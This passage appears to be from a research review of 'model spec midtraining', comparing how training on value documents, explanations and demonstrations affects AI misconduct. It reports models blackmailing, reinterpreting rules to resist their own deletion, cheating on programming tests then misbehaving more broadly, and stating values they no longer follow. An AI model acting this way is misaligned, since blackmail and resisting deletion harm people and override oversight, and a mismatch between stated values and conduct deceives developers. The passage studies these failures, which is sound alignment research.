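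| Training | Qwen2.5-32B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 68% | 54% |
| Demonstrations that include reasoning traces | 48% | 14% |
| Documents about the spec, then demonstrations | 5% | 7% |

Models that had read the documents needed 10 to 60 times fewer demonstrations to reach a similar rate. That comparison leaves out the 41 million tokens of documents, so these models may not have needed less training overall. With enough demonstrations that included reasoning, Qwen3 did about as well without the documents. The documents may therefore be an efficient way to teach something the model could also have learned from many such demonstrations.

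The most useful comparison here comes from Li and colleagues, who wrote three specs with the same five rules. One gave only the rules, another also explained the values behind them, and the third added detailed subrules until it was as long as the one with explanations. They gave each model the same amount of training text. Adding either explanations or subrules reduced misconduct compared with the rules alone.

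The explanations had a clearer advantage in preventing one failure, in which a model reinterprets a rule to justify harm. For example, a model might argue that its own deletion is an irreversible action, which its rules require it to prevent. With Qwen2.5, this happened in 20% of cases under the bare rules, 12% with the subrules and 2% with the explanations. With Qwen3, the rates were 6%, 2% and 0%. The two longer specs were equally long, so extra text alone cannot explain why the explanations did better than the subrules. A model that has learned what a rule is for seems less likely to misinterpret it in this way.

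### Reciting a reason without acting on it

A student model lowers its loss by reproducing the reasons in its training data, just as it does by reproducing a useless step. It could learn to state a reason when someone asks about its values, and learn its conduct as a separate habit. This would resemble the students that wrote "Wait" when there was nothing to reconsider.

Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on documents about the constitution and on stories about admirable AIs, which lowered the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. They worried that the models might only memorise the constitution, but found that models that recalled it better also blackmailed less. However, the models had read different amounts of text, and reading more could have improved recall and conduct independently.

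They also found that a model answered differently when asked what Claude thinks than when asked what "you" think. The difference persisted even in Opus 4.5. To some extent, then, the models had learned the constitution as information about a character called Claude, and did not fully apply it to themselves.

Baines and colleagues found a much wider gap between a model's statements and its choices. They replaced 164 of the 8,192 ambiguous demonstrations, or 2%, with examples in which the dispatcher chose profit over the Charter. The Charter model then chose the Charter's crew 13% of the time, down from 90%. In conversation, its answers still showed knowledge of the rules and a stated preference for following them over making a profit, about as much as before. The reverse change had a smaller effect on the profit model, which made the profitable choice 46% of the time, down from 92%.

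This is somewhat reasonable, because the 164 examples are the only ones that distinguish the two policies, and all of them favour profit. A person who understood the point of the Charter might have dismissed them as mistakes, but the training objective gives a model no reason to. Developers should worry that the model's account of its values no longer matched its behaviour, so questions about those values did not reveal the change.

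Reinforcement learning also weakened the effect of the explanations. Baines and colleagues rewarded a Gemma 4 model's choices on the ambiguous tasks instead of showing it demonstrations. Without a reasoning trace, the model trained on documents about the Charter was only slightly more likely to follow it than a model that was not, and both mostly chose profit. When the model could reason before answering, it often used the Charter to narrow its options, sometimes in phrases found only in the documents, but then chose the more profitable crew anyway.

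Anthropic had better results, as the advantage from its constitutional documents and high-quality conversations lasted through reinforcement learning. But Kutasov and colleagues chose training tasks that target harmlessness, so training rewarded conduct that the documents also recommend. The shipping experiment did not reward following the Charter over making a profit.

*Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026) describes an experiment at Redwood Research that tested whether documents could change the meaning of a behaviour that a model already regards as bad. Models that learn to cheat on flawed programming tests often start to misbehave in unrelated ways. A training prompt that calls the cheating acceptable can prevent this. Jose and Stastny put a similar message into about 56,000 documents, describing cheating as a way to help developers find and fix weaknesses. They trained Llama 3.3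 70B on the documents and then rewarded it for passing programming tests that it could pass by cheating.

Before that last stage, the model seemed to have accepted the explanation. It defended the idea in debates and judged its own cheating more favourably. But once it learned to cheat, it misbehaved more than models that had never read the documents. On a combined scale where higher is worse, its runs scored between 0.37 and 0.55, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for the others. The prompt still worked in the same setting.

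Documents did steer later learning when they taught a new connection. In a separate test, Jose and Stastny used documents to link cheating to particular ethical positions, and models that later learned to cheat adopted those positions. The cheese and shipping experiments may have worked for a similar reason, since their explanations settled a question on which the model had no strong prior leaning. The documents in the other cheating test had to overturn an association the model already had.

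A model might also recognise such documents as a description of how its developer wants it to act, and play along. A commenter on the forum version of *Model Spec Midtraining* raised this concern, and the reply was that a model not yet trained as an assistant has no sense of itself that could lead it to pretend. That answers the concern for the cheese experiment, but not for the replacement dilemmas. The models in those had already been trained as assistants before they read the documents, because the researchers wanted to test the method on finished products.

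### Attempts by other developers

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (March 2026) reports an early failure. The researchers trained a model about the size of OpenAI's o4-mini on 230,000 documents about AIs that choose the ethical action, which also explained why the AIs avoided the alternative. They trained another copy on documents about AIs that choose the harmful action. The two copies differed on multiple-choice questions similar to the documents. But after further training in mathematics, coding and reasoning, they behaved about equally well in most realistic conversations. In tests as agents, neither differed significantly on average from a copy trained without such documents.

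This result suggests that training on documents about well-behaved AIs and their reasons achieves little by itself. It is not quite a failure of model spec midtraining, because the documents were mostly about fictional AIs rather than the principles of the model being trained, and no demonstrations of good conduct followed for the documents to explain. Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026) found in *Alignment midtraining for animals* that the benefit of their documents about values disappeared after 5,000 examples of unrelated instruction training.

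Google DeepMind's *Synthetic document finetuning for instilling positive traits* comes closest to a replication by another large developer. It adapts Li and Kutasov's methods to Gemini 3 Flash. Training on conversations improved the model's behaviour on every safety test, all of which differed from the training data. Training on documents helped on most of the tests, though the team spent many weeks on versions that failed. The early models could list the traits they were supposed to have before they reliably showed them in conversation.

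The models also copied features of the examples that nobody had meant to teach. Many of the sample conversations opened by validating the user's feelings. When the team removed those conversations and retrained the model, it opened this way 20% of the time instead of 26%. This didn't clearly change how often it endorsed a user's delusions, so by that measure the validating openings weren't useful.

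In an earlier attempt, the team wanted Gemini to ask for clarification when a request was unclear. Every example was sensible, but the model learned to ask all the time, even when the question was "What is 1+1?" The documents that later worked best explained both when to follow a trait and when not to, though the team did not test how much those explanations contributed.
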